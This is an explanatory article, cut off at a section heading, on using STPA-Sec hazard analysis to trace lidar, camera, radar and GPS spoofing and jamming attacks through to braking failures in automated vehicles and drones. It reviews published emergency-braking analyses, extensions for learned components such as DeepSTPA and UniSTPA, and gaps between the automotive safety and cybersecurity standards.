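# STPA-Sec analyses of sensor spoofing and adversarial perception attacks on automated vehicles and drones

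## How STPA-Sec traces a false sensor reading to an accident

STPA-Sec is a method for working out how an attacker could cause an accident in an engineered system and what the system must do to prevent it. It extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An analyst using STPA identifies situations in which giving or withholding a command would be dangerous, then looks for what could cause that to happen. STPA-Sec includes deliberate interference among the possible causes.

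STPA-Sec suits automated cars and drones because they steer and brake based on sensor readings, and an attacker can falsify some of those readings from outside the vehicle with light or radio waves, without breaking into any computer. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, reviewed 121 papers and found that earlier surveys rarely followed an attack through to its physical effect. An STPA-Sec analysis traces that path in reverse, starting from the effect and working back to the attack.

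### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model that treats safety as a problem of control. In STAMP, an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible reason for that. Older models treat an accident as a chain of failures, and the standard tools of safety engineering were built on them. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it, while failure modes and effects analysis works forward from the failure of each part. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that this approach worked well enough for electromechanical machines but works less well for software, which can meet its requirements exactly and still cause a crash.

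The Mars Polar Lander accident comes close to a sensor attack. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors on the legs. Unfolding the legs also produced a signal in those sensors. Engineers could have expected this, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, draws the accident as a single loop in which a touchdown signal arrives in mid-air, the computer's record of the situation changes to "on the ground", the computer disables the thrusters, and the lander crashes. The rest of the loop would have been the same if somebody had produced the touchdown signal on purpose.

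### Starting from the loss

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, built STPA-Sec on this likeness between accident and attack. Security analysts commonly begin with threats, asking who might attack, with what skills and through which opening. Young and Leveson started instead with the losses an organisation cannot accept and the vulnerable states that lead to them. On their account, a threat exploits a vulnerable state that the system's structure allowed to arise. The procedure had reached its current form by 2014. Its early steps are the same as in a safety analysis, and the analyst considers intentional actions only at the end, when looking for causes.

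One argument for this order is that lists of threats go out of date. *SoK* (2022), an earlier survey with the same short title (short for "systematization of knowledge"), traced paths from sensor data to a robotic vehicle's final actions and found 77 unexplored threats. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) then described malicious code inside a lidar that waits for a remote signal, whereas earlier lidar attacks had all assumed an adversary outside the sensor. An analyst who had started from a list of external attacks would have to reopen the whole analysis, while one who had written "the sensor reports no object although there is one" would only have to add a cause.

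However, analysts cannot learn what a laser can do to a lidar just by starting from losses. Someone has to bring that knowledge to the last step, and the people who found those new threats did so by studying attacks.

In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) later concluded more broadly that security has to cover more than protecting information and keeping intruders out. Sensor attacks support this view, since the attacker may never enter the system.

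### Four steps and one pedestrian

In a simple invented example, a car with autonomous emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent, approaches a pedestrian at 50 km/h. Its forward sensor reports an empty road.

The analyst first names losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the stakeholders will not accept, here the death or injury of a person. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions, here the car not keeping a safe distance from a person in its path. Leveson and Thomas insist that a hazard describe the whole system and leave out causes, so neither "brake failure" nor "spoofed lidar" qualifies. The analyst then inverts the hazard to get a constraint, that the car must keep a safe distance from people in its path. A constraint can also require a response once the hazard has occurred, for instance that the car detect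 the lost distance and act to avoid a collision.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. The pedestrian example needs only two boxes, a braking controller and the moving car. The controller sends the brake command to the car, and the car sends back information about objects ahead. The controller contains a process model, which is its representation of the car's state and surroundings. In this example, the process model shows a clear road.

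In the third step, the analyst looks for situations in which each command would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four types of unsafe control action and call the set provably complete. The table applies them to the brake command, and its right-hand column previews the fourth step.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example with the brake command | Sensor reading that could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
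| Not given | The car does not brake with a pedestrian in its path | The pedestrian is missing from the data |
| Given | The car brakes hard on a clear road, with a lorry close behind | An object appears where there is none |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car starts braking a second late | The pedestrian appears in the data only at close range |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The car releases the brakes before it has slowed enough | The pedestrian drops out of the data during braking |

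Even a short delay in braking matters. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres each second. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 12 metres to stop, so it travels farther during a one-second delay than it does while braking.

The unsafe control action in the invented case is of the "not given" type, because the controller does not give the brake command while a pedestrian is in the car's path and within stopping distance. The wording has to describe the actual conditions on the road. Leveson and Thomas warn against writing "when the controller believes the road is empty" at this stage, because the false belief is a cause, and the next step covers causes. Reversing the unsafe control action gives the constraint that the controller must give the brake command whenever a pedestrian is in the path and within stopping distance.

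That constraint is correct but does not yet protect against an attacker, because the controller would apply it only if the pedestrian were in its data. To address this, in the fourth step the analyst works backwards from the unsafe control action and writes loss scenarios, which describe what could have caused it. The controller may have failed physically, its algorithm may be flawed, another controller may have sent it an unsafe instruction, or its process model may be wrong. Here the process model is wrong because the sensor reported no object. Leveson and Thomas require the scenario to explain why that feedback was wrong, for example because of fog or mud on the sensor. For security, they also ask how an adversary could affect the feedback, and list the possibilities as "injected, spoofed, tampered, intercepted, or disclosed".

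In one finished scenario, an attacker might flood the sensor's receiver with light so that the pedestrian's reflection doesn't stand out. The sensor then reports no object, the process model stays at "clear", and the controller gives no brake command. The sensor passes on what it receives, the algorithm runs as designed, and the brakes are ready throughout.

A more useful constraint from this scenario is that the car must slow down whenever it cannot confirm that its forward sensor has a working view of the road. This constraint handles fog, mud and a hostile light source alike, which illustrates why Young and Leveson wanted safety and security in one analysis. But it does nothing against an attack that removes only the pedestrian from the scene, because the sensor then appears healthy. That attack needs its own scenario and constraint. An obvious candidate is sensor-diverse fusion, which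 combines sensors that work on different physical principles.

Loss scenarios also include cases where the controller gives the right command but the car does not carry it out, for example because an attacker blocks the message to the brakes. Most attacks on perception belong to the scenarios where the controller's process model is wrong.

The fourth step is also the one that depends most on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly because newcomers get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Published analyses show that real braking systems need far more scenarios than the invented case. *Considering Safety and Security in AV Functions* (Sharma, 2019) uses the names STPA and STPA-Sec, while *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (Shimizu,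 Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) links known attacks to the results of a method it calls STAMP/STPA.

### What the sensors measure and what attacks do to them

A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Jamming or blinding overwhelms its receiver with strong or continuous light, which temporarily degrades or stops its measurements. Spoofing adds false points or shifts the apparent position of an object. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, spoofing is stealthier than jamming but requires precise aim and timing, so it is hard to sustain against a moving vehicle. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for testing lidar perception under attack, covers both injecting and removing points. Earlier work showed that attackers can inject thousands of points in a single frame, enough to form the shape of an object. Ordinary cybersecurity defences have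 trouble detecting these attacks because the tampering happens in the light, before the sensor produces any data. The patch also has a lidar counterpart, a physical object whose shape misleads the learned model that interprets the points.

A camera records light as a flat image, and a neural network marks each object in it with a label and a confidence score. Strong light can saturate the image and blind the camera. An adversarial patch targets the network rather than the camera, using a printed or projected pattern to make the network miss an object or assign the wrong label. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, shows a printed patch on a car's bonnet that prevents YOLOv3, a widely used detector, from detecting the car. Spoofing a camera means presenting it with an image of something that is not there. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes infrared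 projections, invisible to people, that make the network detect objects that do not exist.

Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure the distance and relative speed of objects, so a printed picture does not affect it. Shimizu and colleagues distinguish denial jamming, which prevents detection, from deception jamming, which falsifies the distance or the speed. Deception jamming is a form of spoofing, as that term is used for the other sensors.

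Unlike the other sensors, GPS measures the vehicle's own position. The receiver calculates this position from the arrival times of satellite signals. Jamming drowns out those signals and leaves the vehicle without a GPS position. Spoofing supplies a false position, and the vehicle may then steer a course that would be correct only if that position were true. Blinding and patches don't apply to GPS. Drones and ground robots often get their global position from satellites. According to Zhang and colleagues, self-driving cars also match their sensor data against detailed maps to determine which lane they are in.

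### Hidden objects and phantom objects

An attack on lidar, camera or radar usually causes one of two errors in the process model. The model either omits a real object (a hidden object), as in the pedestrian case, or includes one that does not exist (a phantom object). Camera and lidar attacks can each cause either error. The two errors lead to different unsafe control actions, a missing brake command for a hidden object and an unwanted one for a phantom. A remedy for one error can also worsen the other, since a car that brakes on weaker evidence is harder to fool by hiding a pedestrian but easier to fool with a phantom.

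Neither error has to end in harm. Zhang and colleagues write that "component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm", and they trace what happens when lidar spoofing creates a phantom vehicle ahead. To cause hard braking directly, the phantom has to appear very close, and placing one within 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors. The researchers consider another path more feasible. A phantom that is farther away, seems to move and persists from frame to frame enters the car's tracking system. The software that predicts the movement of other vehicles then projects its path into a near collision, and the car brakes hard.

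An analyst who completes all four steps of STPA-Sec knows which false sensor readings could lead to a collision. The method is not meant to estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed; that takes experiments. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, and they keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard against it exists.

### Between two standards

Sensor attacks do not fit neatly into the international safety standards that carmakers use. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers systems that have no fault but are not good enough for the situation, and it applies especially where a vehicle depends on complex sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies errors in outward-looking sensors, assigns a light detector that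 has lost sensitivity mainly to ISO 26262, and a beam scattered by droplets or dust in the air to ISO 21448. A hostile light source could leave the same gap in the data, but ISO 21448 excludes "cybersecurity threats" (ISO, 2022).

Those threats fall under ISO/SAE 21434, which sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from concept to decommissioning. It does not prescribe specific technology or solutions (ISO, 2021). Shimizu and colleagues concluded that ISO 21448 does not consider attackers, that ISO/SAE 21434 does not cover specific threats such as sensor attacks, and that nobody had yet addressed the safety of automated systems under such attacks.

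They were writing in March 2021, before the final edition of either standard, and their conclusion holds better for ISO 21448, which excludes attackers, than for ISO/SAE 21434. The latter covers components and their interfaces, so its scope allows a manufacturer to include lidar spoofing in a threat assessment. But the guidance on how imperfect perception leads to dangerous driving is in ISO 21448. STPA-Sec can connect the two because its loss scenarios can include both fog and an attacker's laser as causes of the same missing brake command.

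The division will probably last for some years. Krzeszewski, who helps lead the joint working group, reported in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025) that the new edition will keep the same scope, and that development was to start in 2026 and take more than three years. ISO is also preparing a second edition of ISO 21448, which was a working draft as of July 2026 and still excludes cybersecurity threats. All these standards are for road vehicles, so they don't cover GPS spoofing of drones.

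### Vehicle analyses that never reach the sensors

A vehicle study that uses STPA-Sec does not necessarily cover perception. In *Cybersafety Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis and Mitigation for Mobility-as-a-Service*, Lee and Madnick (2021) examine a fleet of self-driving taxis with a method they call cybersafety, which they base on STPA and STPA-Sec. Their introduction describes the fatal Tesla crash in Florida in May 2016, in which, by Tesla's account, the system mistook the high white side of a lorry for an overhead sign and did not brake. The lorry was in effect hidden from the system, though no attacker was involved. But the analysis is about over-the-air software updates. Lee and Madnick identify 15 unsafe control actions and print seven of them, which concern service agreements, operating procedures and updates that arrive late, not at all or without authorisation.

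For that purpose the method did well, identifying more hazards than CHASSIS, an alternative technique for analysing safety and security together. But adding scenarios at the end would not be enough to extend the study to sensor attacks, because the gap begins in its first step, which lists four hazards: adversaries take over safety-critical functions, a vehicle runs unsafe or outdated software, adversaries compromise the supporting network or infrastructure, and a vehicle travels on an unsafe or unauthorised road. GPS spoofing might fall under the fourth, but none of them covers a taxi that brakes hard for a phantom car on an ordinary road. This can happen when the taxi's software is up to date, its network is intact and no adversary has taken over its functions.

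## Setting the scope and drawing the control structure so that sensor attacks show up

The pedestrian example lists only one hazard, that the car does not keep a safe distance from a person in its path. But one of its unsafe control actions, braking hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind, does not lead to that hazard. Leveson and Thomas treat an unsafe control action without a hazard as a sign that a hazard may be missing, and they advise the analyst to revise the list. The analyst makes several decisions of this kind before looking for attacks, and these decisions determine which sensor attacks the last step can find.

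### Which outcomes count as losses

A short list of losses makes an analysis easier to finish and test. A team building AEB, for example, can limit its analysis to the frontal collisions it wants to prevent. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. They also want the team to write down any losses it deliberately leaves out.

A list limited to frontal collisions covers hidden objects but leaves out phantoms, because a car that brakes hard for a phantom hits nothing in front of it. Shimizu and colleagues, for example, describe braking too soon as a matter of passenger comfort. At motorway speed it can be much worse. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) uses a collision with another vehicle after unintended full braking as its example of damage from an attack. In the pedestrian example, the loss "death or injury of a person" already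 includes the people in the lorry, but the analysis needs a second hazard, in which the car slows so sharply that traffic behind cannot keep a safe distance.

For automated motorway driving, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) also count traffic violations, congestion and lost user trust as losses in *UniSTPA*. Under this definition, a car that stops for a phantom obstacle and blocks a lane has caused a loss even if nobody is hurt.

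For drones, the main scoping question is usually whether a failed mission counts as a loss. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) analysed a simulated drone delivering a package through a forest and included loss of the mission objective. One of their unsafe control actions is avoiding an obstacle that is not there, which a phantom object would cause. They link this action only to the hazard of the drone failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre, but a series of gentle detours that drained the battery would lead to another hazard on their list, failure to reach the destination.

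A lopsided set of unsafe control actions suggests that the losses or hazards are defined too narrowly. For example, if nearly all the unsafe control actions involve a command the vehicle failed to give, the analysis has probably left out attacks that make the vehicle detect objects that aren't there.

### Where the system ends

Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around the parts the designers can at least partly control. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), starts from the electronic equipment and software that perform a function such as braking. Engineers may consider systems outside the vehicle, but the standard does not cover them. An analyst following the standard identifies assets, or things of value, such as a sensor or the data it sends, and asks what could compromise their confidentiality, integrity or availability.

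A stop sign with stickers on it fits this procedure badly. The sign is not part of the vehicle, and the camera's data are intact because they accurately record the altered sign. The same is true of a human figure projected onto the road. The car may run the stop sign or brake for the projected figure even though nobody has touched its electronics.

A manufacturer can still defend the narrow boundary. It doesn't own the road signs and cannot guard them, and a boundary around the electronics matches what it designs, buys and has to document. A wider boundary can also produce scenarios that nobody on the project can act on. But some of the cheapest attacks take place at the roadside. The standard also leaves some room for a wider boundary, because its definition of a weakness includes any characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and a network that misreads a stickered sign arguably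 has one. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that a threat analysis of vehicle perception by Ghosh and colleagues did include attacks on traffic signs.

In an STPA diagram, the analyst can leave the sign outside the system but draw it as a source of input to the camera. The constraint then goes on the car, for instance that it must not decide whether to stop at a junction from the camera's reading alone. The diagram should also include anything that could contradict that reading. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, attacks on signs lead to a broken traffic rule only if the car has no map data to check against, so the map belongs in the structure too.

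If every loss scenario in a finished analysis begins in a cable, a network or a processor, the system boundary was probably drawn too narrowly to include sensor attacks.

### One box for the sensors, or several

Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with an abstract control structure and leaving sensors out until the fourth step. This gives quick results and works before anyone has chosen the hardware. Shimizu and colleagues kept the sensors inside the braking unit's box for brevity, although their simulator models each sensor, fusion and tracking separately. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German STPA study of a highly automated vehicle, separates processes, sensors, controllers and actuators throughout, and contrasts this with the very abstract example in ISO 21448.

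A more detailed control structure takes more work to analyze. Leveson and Thomas list seven general ways in which feedback can be missing or wrong, so a single sensor box raises seven questions for each unsafe control action. Splitting it into separate boxes for camera, radar, lidar and GPS raises that number to 28, not counting questions about the software that processes their data or about combinations of errors.

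But a single box hides readings that share a cause. Zhang and colleagues describe two cases that matter for any plan to rely on several sensors:

- One physical object can escape detection by the camera and the lidar together. The two sensors use different physical principles, but they are looking at the same object.
- A false GPS position can distort lidar data. The car moves while the lidar is scanning, so software corrects the points using an estimate of the car's motion, and a false position can corrupt that correction. The attacker never aims anything at the lidar.

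If the control structure shows sensing as a single box, an analyst might write "sensors report no object" and propose adding a second sensor. That won't help if the second sensor misses the same object or relies on the same false position.

Besides splitting the box, the analyst has to draw the scene as a common source, with an arrow to each sensor that views it. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure does not usually show purely physical or geometric relationships, and the camera and lidar are related physically, through the object that deceives both. The GPS case needs an arrow from the position estimate to the lidar processing.

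Separate boxes for perception, fusion and tracking also help, because an error can change in each of them. Zhang and colleagues include attacks that slow perception so that a correct result arrives too late, even if they hide nothing. They also point out that tracking can turn a phantom that appears in only some frames into a steady object. These problems need different remedies, because a time limit on perception does not remove a phantom that is already being tracked.

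A reasonable rule is to start with one box and split it wherever two parts could fail for different reasons or need different constraints. The structure is too coarse if scenarios that need different remedies have the same wording, and too fine if many scenarios differ only in the name of the box and lead to the same constraint.

### Opening up a learned component with DeepSTPA

Ordinary braking software might store a value such as "road clear", which an analyst can write into the process model. A neural network has no such value, only millions of numerical weights that developers set by training it on examples. If it misses a pedestrian, the cause may be in those examples.

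Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed how analysts had applied STPA to systems that learn. They found 144 papers, of which 31 had done so. Most of the 31 considered only the system in operation, leaving out its development, and all of them treated a whole component as the smallest unit of analysis. Five covered security as well as safety, and four of those were on automated vehicles. The one study of drones covered only safety.

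DeepSTPA, a method by Qi and colleagues, keeps the steps of STPA and adds two things to the control structure. The first is the neural network's development, which includes data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. Developers appear in the diagram as controllers, and their design choices are control actions that can be unsafe. The second is the network's internal structure, with its layers drawn as separate boxes.

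Their case study is an AEB controller that learns by trial and error. For each available action, its network estimates the total reward that will follow, and the controller picks the action with the highest estimate. Plain STPA can find the obvious unsafe control action, that the component does not provide the correct signal. DeepSTPA traces it further:

| Part of the enlarged structure | What goes wrong in the case study |
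|---|---|
| Preparing the training environment | The developer designs an incomplete reward, for example one that neglects a secondary goal |
| Training | The developer chooses the wrong training settings |
| Inside the network, early layer | The layer scans the input too coarsely and extracts too little information |
| Inside the network, final choice | The estimated reward differs from the true one |

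For the last of these, Qi and colleagues suggest causes such as poor performance on unfamiliar data and rewards that come too rarely during training. Their safety requirements include more varied training data and more frequent reward signals.

They then compare DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA of AEB. They rate plain STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", but they rate cost and complexity as low for plain STPA and high for DeepSTPA. These are the developers' own ratings, and they give no count of hazards or scenarios to support them, so the higher cost is more credible than the "comprehensively" rating. DeepSTPA also does not clearly separate unsafe control actions from their causes. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, a wrong reward estimate is a cause of an unsafe control action, because nobody commands it.

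Qi and colleagues do not call their method STPA-Sec, and the braking case includes no attack. An analyst could still extend the method to security in two ways that they don't try. They add "perturbed" as a subtype of unsafe control action, which could cover an adversarial patch. An analyst could also use the development loop to ask whether the training data included pedestrians in glaring light or whether an outsider could have altered the data.

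### End-to-end driving and UniSTPA

Breaking a component into its parts is harder when a single network does most of the driving. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes end-to-end models that turn raw sensor data directly into steering and braking commands or into points for the car to drive through. Such a model may not produce a list of detected objects that an analyst could check for a pedestrian.

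Kou and colleagues distinguish monolithic models, which merge perception, planning and control into one network, from modular models, which keep them as separate parts with defined connections but train them together. UniSTPA, their extension of STPA, covers only modular models, where the analyst still has a perception module to examine. It does not solve the problem of the missing perception output in monolithic models.

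Within that limit, the method resembles DeepSTPA. It covers five stages of the system's life (information gathering, data preparation, training, verification and deployment) and, within the driving model, perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. The case study is a motorway function that drives itself under set conditions and hands control back to the driver when it reaches its limits. Kou and colleagues list four losses, six hazards and 14 representative unsafe control actions, only three of which belong to deployment. The others include leaving tunnel entrances out of the training scenes and training a perception module that misses small debris on the road.

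They argue that plain STPA would miss most of these. It would if the analyst looked only at the car in operation, but the analyst could still reach many of them in the fourth step, as reasons for a flawed control algorithm. Drawing the development stages in the control structure mainly makes them harder to overlook.

In Kou and colleagues' analysis, the unsafe control action closest to a sensor attack is failing to resolve conflicting sensor data at high speed. They trace it to causes such as sensor calibration errors and a poor rule for trusting one source over the others. They require the car to keep reassessing how reliable each sensor is and to detect anomalies. They also design monitors for the car's motion, perception and planned path. Depending on the risk, the system can ask the driver to take over, reduce its performance, escalate to another function or shut down.

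These measures could help when a blinded camera disagrees with a working lidar, but they would do less against an object that deceives both sensors, because the sensors would agree. Kou and colleagues do not analyse an attack or call their method STPA-Sec, and they mention security only when reviewing earlier work. Their case study was also done only on paper, without testing whether the monitors work.

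If the controller is a model that cannot be divided, the analyst can divide the mission instead, as Senczyszyn and colleagues do in RL-STPA, which is also not a form of STPA-Sec. They split a drone's flight into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, then disturbed the conditions and observed its behaviour. In 20 simulated flights around a single tree, the drone succeeded every time without wind, but only 55 per cent of the time in a 9-metre-per-second wind and 40 per cent at 18. Even in still air, it sometimes came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres, a hazard that the success rate did not show.

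The method can also add random sensor noise, delay data and block up to half of the field of view, though the published tests varied only wind and obstacles. Blocking part of the view resembles a blinding attack, but random noise represents spoofing poorly because an attacker chooses the error that does the most harm. The penalty for flying too close uses the distance that the lidar measures, so spoofing the lidar would distort the score as well as affect the flight. Tests adapted to attacks would need to take the true distance from the simulator.

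An analyst can reasonably treat a learned component as a single box when the analysis only needs constraints on the vehicle around it, such as a speed limit in poor visibility. This approach has failed if a scenario ends with "the network missed the pedestrian" and the constraint is that the network must not miss pedestrians. The opposite mistake is to list many developer errors without connecting them to a command the vehicle gives.

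### A control structure for a car with four sensors

The following illustrative structure combines the modular architecture that Zhang and colleagues describe with the development loop from DeepSTPA. The structure for a real car would need more boxes.

The moving car in its surroundings is at the bottom of the control structure. The camera, radar and lidar observe the scene, and each sends data to its own detection software. The GPS receiver picks up satellite signals. A localisation box combines the GPS position with camera and lidar data and a detailed map to estimate where the car is, and sends the estimate to the planner and the lidar processing.

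Fusion merges the detected objects into one list. Tracking follows each object over time, and prediction estimates where it will go. The planner's process model consists of these objects, their expected paths and the car's own position. The planner sends a path and speed to a motion controller, which commands the brakes, steering and motor. The car's movement changes the scene, and the loop starts again. At a higher level of the control structure, developers select training data and release the networks that the detectors use.

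If AEB works from radar alone, it needs its own controller box with its own arrow to the brakes, because fusion elsewhere in the car does not protect it.

| Where false data can enter | What enters | Possible error in the process model |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | A stickered sign, a projected figure, or an object that detectors miss | A misread sign, a phantom object, or an object hidden from camera and lidar together |
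| Camera | Strong, laser or infrared light, or sound that distorts the image | A hidden or phantom object, or a misread traffic light |
| Radar | False echoes or jamming, or reflections from a specially made tag | A hidden or phantom object, or a wrong distance or speed |
| Lidar | Added, missing or shifted points | A hidden or phantom object, or a wrong position for the car |
| GPS receiver | False satellite signals | A wrong position for the car |
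| Link from localisation to lidar processing | A correction based on a false position | Missed or misplaced objects |
| Map | Missing or altered entries | A wrong speed limit or lane |
| Training data | Unrepresentative or altered examples | Objects that a detector repeatedly misses or mislabels |

The first six rows draw on attacks that Zhang and colleagues catalogue. The last two adapt developer mistakes described in DeepSTPA and UniSTPA to cover deliberate tampering, which neither team analysed.

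Fusion, tracking and prediction have no row because sensor attacks reach them through the boxes below them. According to Zhang and colleagues, a false reading continues up the structure past fusion only if it outweighs the other sensors. They also list attacks in which every reading is true, such as driving a real car in a way that misleads the prediction software, or placing a real object where the planner will brake for it unnecessarily. To catch these attacks, the analyst also has to mark prediction and planning, even though no false data enters there.

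## Emergency braking under radar jamming, lidar blinding and camera patches

Two teams have published STPA analyses of AEB that count attacks among the causes, though neither is a pure STPA-Sec study. *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) covers safety and security in a single STPA and mentions STPA-Sec only in passing. Shimizu and colleagues, most of them engineers at Mitsubishi Electric, used ordinary STPA to find hazardous scenarios, then matched known sensor attacks to them and simulated one of the resulting attack scenarios. AEB suits both approaches because nearly everything depends on one command, so an analyst can follow a single attack from the sensor to the collision.

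### One command in a driverless car

Sharma and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo and two suppliers, started with an existing automated vehicle that needed a formal safety analysis. They chose its automatic emergency braking (AEB) because it matters for safety and was self-contained enough to analyze in the time they had. The car is a Level 4 vehicle, which drives itself under set conditions with nobody supervising, so no driver will brake if AEB fails to.

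They list three accidents, which is their word for losses:

- A1: the car collides with a mobile object.
- A2: the car collides with an immobile object.
- A3: passengers suffer injuries without a collision, for example from sudden braking.

"Mobile" here means able to move, whether or not the object is moving. The team chose this definition after noticing that a dustbin can stand still and then roll into the road. A mailbox on the car's detailed map counts as immobile until the wind tears it loose, after which the car has to find it with its sensors. The distinction is also useful for security, although the team doesn't use it that way, because the car can use its map to check whether a sensor has missed a mailbox but not whether it has missed a pedestrian.

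The published hazards include AH1, in which the car does not keep a minimum safe distance from a mobile object ahead, and AH2, in which it comes too close to a prohibited area such as a landslide site. In AH3, the occupants experience g-forces above the car's safety threshold. Together, AH3 and A3 bring phantom objects into the analysis, since a car that brakes hard for nothing can hurt the people inside. The hazards cover a collision from a vehicle behind less well, because A1 could include one but AH1 concerns only objects in front.

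The braking force command is either disengaged at 0 per cent or engaged at a level up to 100 per cent. AEB has to engage this command once the car is closer to an object than the "collision imminent braking distance", the distance at which normal braking has not been enough. This distance depends on the car's speed and the state of the road.

In UCA 1, the first unsafe control action, AEB does not provide the command when the car is inside that distance. In UCA 3, AEB brakes there, but with less force than the car needs. The corresponding safety constraints require AEB to provide the command and to brake with enough force.

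A hidden object leads to UCA 1. UCA 3 requires a subtler error, such as an object that seems farther away or slower than it is. Deception jamming of a radar produces such errors. Sharma and colleagues do not make this connection, but an analyst could add deception jamming as a cause of UCA 3 without changing the unsafe control action.

A false reading of the car's own speed could do similar damage. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car in the earlier pedestrian example needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only about 6 from 35 km/h. If the speed reading is 35 km/h when the car is doing 50, a controller that calculates braking distance from that reading will start braking with only about half the distance it needs.

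### Four blocks, four faults, four reasons

To find causes, Sharma and colleagues built a table in which the analyst combines any entry in one column with any entry in the others.

| Block in the control loop | What is wrong with the information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Missing | Spoofing |
| Controller | Inadequate | Component failure |
| Actuator | Incorrect | Electrical requirements not met |
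| Controlled process | Delayed | Communication failure |

This gives 64 combinations for each scenario, 16 of them with spoofing as the reason. Sharma's thesis, which covers the same analysis, works through an example in which the car cannot compute an object's predicted path because information from the car's own speed sensor is missing. The reason may be spoofing, a failed component, an electrical problem or a communication failure.

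The table is useful for security because spoofing comes up at every block, even if no one on the team has thought about attackers. Sharma and colleagues also recorded the reasoning behind each cause in a separate table, which helped them find mistakes. They hoped to automate the whole step.

But "spoofing" has to cover every kind of attack, including jamming and blinding, which makes the result less precise. The sensors also share one row, so a jammed radar and a camera deceived by a patch get the same entry even though they need different remedies.

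The requirements have the same weakness. Two of those in the thesis concern the sensor interface. It must be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault, and comply with ASIL D, the strictest safety level in ISO 26262. It must also be secured as SAE J3061, an earlier guidebook on vehicle cybersecurity, recommends. Both are sensible for the connection between sensor and controller, but neither would stop a jammer or a patch, because even a perfectly secure interface would deliver the message "no object" intact.

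To meet the second requirement, Sharma proposes an evidential network, which combines uncertain evidence from several detectors. The test bed is a vehicle on a treadmill, observed by a camera and three monitors for its motion, computers and network. The calculated combined detection rate ranges from 60 to 88 per cent depending on the quality of the monitors, and the false-alarm rate from 8 to 53 per cent. One attack is called GPS spoofing but changes the coordinates in the car's messages, and the other attacks also target software, messages or equipment on the test bed. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether AEB would brake for a pedestrian under jamming.

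### What Sharma and colleagues left out

The team wrote twelve scenarios. The causes began to repeat after three, so the team analysed only the basic scenarios and dropped the detailed ones, including those caused by problems with feedback.

The repetition probably came from the table, because applying the same 64 combinations to every scenario produces the same causes, however different the scenarios are. Leveson had already said in 2015 that the term "causal factors" was a mistake because it led people to treat causes like a checklist, according to JASA's *STPA 分析での HCF（ハザード因果要因）から LS(損失シナリオ）への変遷の理由*, a Japanese note on why STPA now uses the term "loss scenarios" instead.

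Sensor attacks are feedback problems, so the cut removed the scenarios that would have described them. Spoofing remained in the table, but without an account of what happens next. If a radar loses a pedestrian for half a second, the effect depends on whether the tracking software retains the pedestrian's track, whether a camera also has a view, and how far away the car is. A list of causes cannot include that information, so the constraints are general. Thomas's later method gives each scenario a fixed grammar, much like that of an unsafe control action. A team using it could still drop scenarios, but a reviewer could more easily identify the missing ones.

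The other decision was to assume that all components work correctly. This seems inconsistent with a table that lists component failure as a reason, but the thesis limits the assumption to the time of production, so components can still fail later. The assumption matters surprisingly little for sensor attacks, because a jammed radar and a camera that records a patch are both working as designed.

Two narrower assumptions weaken the analysis more. One is that the sensors are well maintained, with clean lenses. Dirty lenses are the everyday reason to require a car to slow down when it cannot confirm a working view of the road. Because the team ruled them out, only the threat of an attack is left to justify that constraint.

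The other assumption is that AEB always has predictions of where surrounding objects will move. This excludes the case in which no prediction arrives, although blinding a sensor can remove the data the car needs to make one. Sharma and colleagues do consider a wrong prediction, where an object passes closer than the car expects and AEB sends no command. They suggest faulty image processing as one possible cause, which is close to the effect of a camera patch.

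They count their assumptions as part of the residual risk, the remaining risk that somebody has to accept, and write that these assumptions would be worth examining under a wider scope. The team still compared the requirements with the existing vehicle and used them to change its design, although the paper does not list the changes.

### From five constraints to 102 attack scenarios

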